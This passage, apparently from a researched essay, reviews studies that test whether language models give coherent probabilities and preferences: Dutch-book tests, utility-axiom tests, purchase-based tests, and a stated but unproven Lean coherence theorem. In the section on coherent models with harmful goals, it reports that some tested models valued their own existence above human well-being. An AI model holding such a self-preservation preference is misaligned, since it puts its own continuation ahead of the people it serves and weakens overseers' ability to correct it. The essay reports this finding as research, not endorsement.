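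There is some evidence of pressure toward coherence. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) surveys research on whether language models are coherent. It reports that Chandak and colleagues trained a model to forecast events and found that its forecasts became harder to exploit, although the training did not target consistency. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, so a developer who rewards accuracy may get some coherence without training for it.

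Other results suggest that further training does not always make models more coherent. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The models generally satisfied transitivity, and the only violations came from the Chat and Instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to converse and follow instructions.

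### Dutch books against language models

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in the probabilities that the language models Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemma-4-31B and the older Qwen-2.5-32B gave for future events. For each of three requirements, they wrote ten sets of related questions and asked for a single number between 0 and 1 as the answer to each question. The table shows some of Gemini's answers from separate chats, with the loss it would make by trading one unit bet on each event at those prices.

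| Requirement | Events | Gemini's probabilities | Sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its complement add up to 1 | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026; it does not | 0.35 and 0.88 | 0.23 |
| The same | A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election; someone else does | 0.50 and 0.55 | 0.05 |
| A narrower event is no more probable | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass in October 2026; at least 75% | 0.60 and 0.80 | At least 0.20 |
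| Two descriptions of one event get the same probability | An India–Pakistan conflict causes at least 1,000 deaths before 2027; its death toll reaches four figures | 0.03 and 0.10 | 0.07 |

When the researchers asked each question in a new chat, more than half of the question sets produced a violation for almost every model and requirement. Violations fell to three of the 30 sets for Gemini and one for Gemma when all the questions in a set were asked in one chat. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no shared memory across conversations.

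Which figure matters depends on what counts as the agent. If a company lets a model quote prices to customers, an exploiter can open two chats, sell in one and buy in the other. The company loses money even if the model is coherent within each chat. The package assumption needs no further justification here, because the model can't refuse a bet in one chat based on what happened in the other. Within one chat, the model has its earlier answer in context and can match it.

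Some of the violations may not be genuine. The researchers sampled answers with some randomness, so a model might give two different numbers to the same question asked twice. Some pairs of questions also lack the logical relation that the test requires. One pair equates "courts block" certain postal-ballot restrictions with "courts strike down" the restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily and later uphold it, so Qwen's answers of 0.70 and 0.60 are coherent. Another pair covers whether Elon Musk will "be removed" as Tesla's chief executive and whether he will still hold the post, but leaves out the possibility that he resigns.

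The appendix also contains an error that a proof assistant would catch. When two descriptions have different probabilities, the agent in the appendix buys the bet with the lower price and sells the one with the higher price. These trades give the agent a sure gain, and reversing both of them gives the Dutch book. The error does not affect the results, since the test only checks whether the two numbers differ.

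Filbry and colleagues count every violation equally because a bookmaker can multiply the stakes. Andrews instead proposes a penalty that measures the size of a violation, defined as the bookmaker's largest guaranteed profit when the absolute values of the stakes add up to at most 1. By duality, the penalty equals the smallest correction that would make the answers coherent, where the size of a correction is the largest change to any one answer. It is therefore zero exactly when the answers are coherent. For Gemini's answers about Taiwan, the penalty is 0.115, because lowering both answers by that amount makes them add up to 1. For the US election, it is 0.025.

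Both methods treat a stated probability as a price at which the model would trade, but neither involves a real bet. Andrews cites work by Yamin and colleagues in which models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their decisions. Such a model could lose money through its actions even if it passed every test of its stated probabilities, and it could fail those tests without losing money.

Filbry and colleagues also tested how models update on evidence. In a task about invented proteins, the prompt supplied a prior and the exact distribution of each measurement. After one measurement, the correct probability of the leading protein was 0.967. Gemma gave 0.643 when it had to answer immediately and 0.967 when it could write out its reasoning first. In a harder case with no exact formula, Gemini described a simulation it could not run and gave 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability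 was about 0.26. With a Python tool, it wrote a working simulation and came within 0.015 of every correct value. The wrong answers are errors in calculating from a prior the researchers supplied. They would expose a model to the Lewis–Teller bets only if it also bet on that prior beforehand.

### Tests of the utility axioms

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which state of the world they preferred. They then sampled triples of outcomes and estimated how often the preferences formed a cycle. The largest models had cycles in fewer than 1% of triples. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight ways to answer three comparisons are cyclic.

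The evidence on completeness is much weaker. The prompt allowed only the answers "A" and "B", so a model could not report a gap in its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a proxy for completeness and found that larger models were more decisive. But an agent that is indifferent between all options has complete preferences without being decisive, and an agent with gaps in its preferences can still pick the same option every time.

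Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that models satisfied them more often when they could reason before answering. To test completeness, they asked each question twice, with the options in reverse order the second time, and counted a violation if the model changed its preference or gave an answer such as "incomparable". A model that always picks the first option listed would fail this test, but it would have looked indifferent in the earlier study because Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the two orders.

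The prompts for continuity and independence included an instruction to maximize monetary gain. The tests therefore measure whether the model can follow that instruction, and reveal little about any preferences of its own. The continuity test compared a sure $20 with a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the probability of $30 in steps of five percentage points. A model passed if it switched options only once. An agent that refused the gamble unless $30 was certain would pass, although its preferences violate continuity. As Andrews points out, continuity conditions place no restriction on preferences over a finite set of options.

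Tak and colleagues print a transcript that shows how hard a single answer can be to interpret. A Qwen model had to choose between $20 and $30. Its written reasoning dwelt on its inability to receive money and ended with the conclusion that it should answer "Indifferent", but it then chose the $30.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, challenge the finding that larger models are more coherent. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote six variants of each, three worse and three better, to form a ladder of seven steps. They kept 100 ladders whose order another model confirmed, and compared every step with each of 30 fixed alternatives 20 times. A model passed on a given ladder and alternative if it chose each step at least as often as every worse step.

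| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the middle-sized model did best in both columns. The two studies conflict less than they seem, because one test is harder to pass than the other. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 usually differ a lot, so even a fairly noisy judge will rarely produce a cycle. But neighbouring steps on a ladder differ only slightly, and a single reversal among seven steps counts as a failure. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that the test is strict and add measures of the overall trend.

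Their test also cannot identify gaps. They reason correctly that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, but if the model has a gap between A and B, improving A may make no difference. If the model then chooses consistently, its seven results are flat and it passes. If it chooses at random, the results fluctuate and it will usually fail, although none of its preferences conflict.

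Andrews proposes two further tests, which use purchases instead of pairwise comparisons. In the first, a model spends a budget at various prices. Suppose apples and bananas cost $1 each, and the model spends $4 on two of each when it could have bought four apples. Later it has $8, apples cost $2 and bananas $1, and it buys four apples, although two of each would have cost only $6. No utility function that values more fruit fits both purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases fits some such utility function exactly when it contains no conflict of this kind, including conflicts that involve more than two purchases.

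The standard measure of these conflicts is the smallest proportional cut in the budgets that removes them. In the fruit example, the measure is zero despite the conflict, because four apples cost exactly the first budget and any cut makes them unaffordable. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if the tester draws the prices independently from continuous distributions and the model always spends its whole budget. Under those conditions, this measure too is zero exactly when the choices are coherent. He reports that GPT-3.5 came very close to full consistency in a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, but that the study used only two goods and few budgets.

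The second test checks beliefs and preferences together. A model buys claims that pay $1 if it rains and claims that pay $1 if it stays dry. In one round, rain claims cost twice as much as dry claims, but the model buys more rain claims. A risk-averse or risk-neutral buyer would do this only if it believed rain was at least twice as likely as dry weather. In the next round, the prices are equal and the model buys more dry claims, which such a buyer would do only if it believed dry weather was at least as likely as rain. No single belief fits both rounds. The penalty for such conflicts is zero exactly when one belief and one utility function with diminishing or constant returns explain every purchase. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no published test of this kind on language models, and his own paper contains no experiments.

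He also recommends assigning the model one role for each batch of questions, because answers given in different roles need not agree. That makes the test fairer, but a pass then applies only to that role.

### Coherent models with harmful goals

Suppose an agent satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and has utility function u. An agent with exactly the opposite preferences also satisfies them, with utility function −u. So if the axioms permit an agent that promotes human welfare, they also permit one that minimizes it.

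The tests above share this limit. Andrews stresses that a model with a terrible prior and a terrible utility function could reduce all his penalties to zero, so developers would still need other ways to evaluate and train it. Mazeika and colleagues report that some of the models they consider coherent valued their own existence above human well-being. When they retrained one model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell. That result concerns the content of the model's values, which no coherence axiom restricts.

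Coherence may still be useful for safety. Ajayi and colleagues argue that nobody can trust an agent whose choices in one situation don't help predict its choices in another. But predictability helps only if people can find out the agent's goals and act on that knowledge. A coherent agent with harmful goals would also waste less effort pursuing them.

### A coherence theorem with its hypotheses stated

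A version of Yudkowsky's claim does hold for trees without chance events. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and the agent meets three conditions. It always makes the same choice between any two outcomes, it ignores options it can no longer reach, and it uses backward induction. Then it avoids dominated outcomes in every finite tree if and only if some utility function fits both its choices and its strict preferences. With the definitions of `Tree`, `solve` and `Dominated` used for money pumps, the statement in Lean could be:

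```
theorem coherent_iff {O : Type} [Fintype O]
    (pref : O → O → Prop) (pick : O → O → Bool)
    (decides : ∀ x y, x ≠ y → pick x y = !pick y x) :
    (∀ t : Tree O, ¬ Dominated pref t (solve pick t)) ↔
    ∃ u : O → ℕ, (∀ x y, pick x y → u y ≤ u x) ∧
      (∀ x y, pref x y → u y < u x) := by
  sorry
```

The `sorry` stands in for a proof that is short on paper. If such a utility function exists, the agent avoids dominated outcomes for the same reason as a traveller who fills the gaps in their ranking. For the other direction, suppose the agent picks x₁ over x₂, x₂ over x₃, and so on down to xₙ, but strictly prefers xₙ to x₁. Suppose also that it is offered x₁, then x₂ if it refuses, and so on, and gets xₙ if it refuses everything. Backward induction leads it to take x₁, which is dominated. An agent that avoids dominated outcomes therefore has no such chain. We can then define the utility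 of an outcome as the number of outcomes reachable from it by following chains of picks downward, counting the outcome itself.

A checked proof would settle whether any coherence theorem exists. It would not establish that AI systems maximize *expected* utility, because the trees contain no lotteries. It would also show exactly how Thornley's agent avoids the theorem's conclusion by taking account of options it has turned down. Completeness is not among the hypotheses, but `decides` has a similar effect because it requires a fixed choice between every two outcomes. Language models whose answers change with the order of the options do not satisfy it.

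An experiment could test whether a given AI system ignores the options it has turned down. Mazeika and colleagues, Tak and colleagues and Ajayi and colleagues all ask models for isolated comparisons, which cannot reveal this. A tester could instead offer the model the overpriced scuba holiday, A⁻, in exchange for a safari in two situations, first when the model has just given up the cheaper scuba holiday, A, for the safari, and second when it has held the safari from the start. A model that sometimes accepts in both situations is open to the money pump for completeness. If it sometimes accepts in the second but never in the first, it is behaving like Thornley's agent. A model that refuses in both may have a complete ranking, or it may just prefer to keep what it has, which the tester could check by letting it start with A⁻ and offering the safari.
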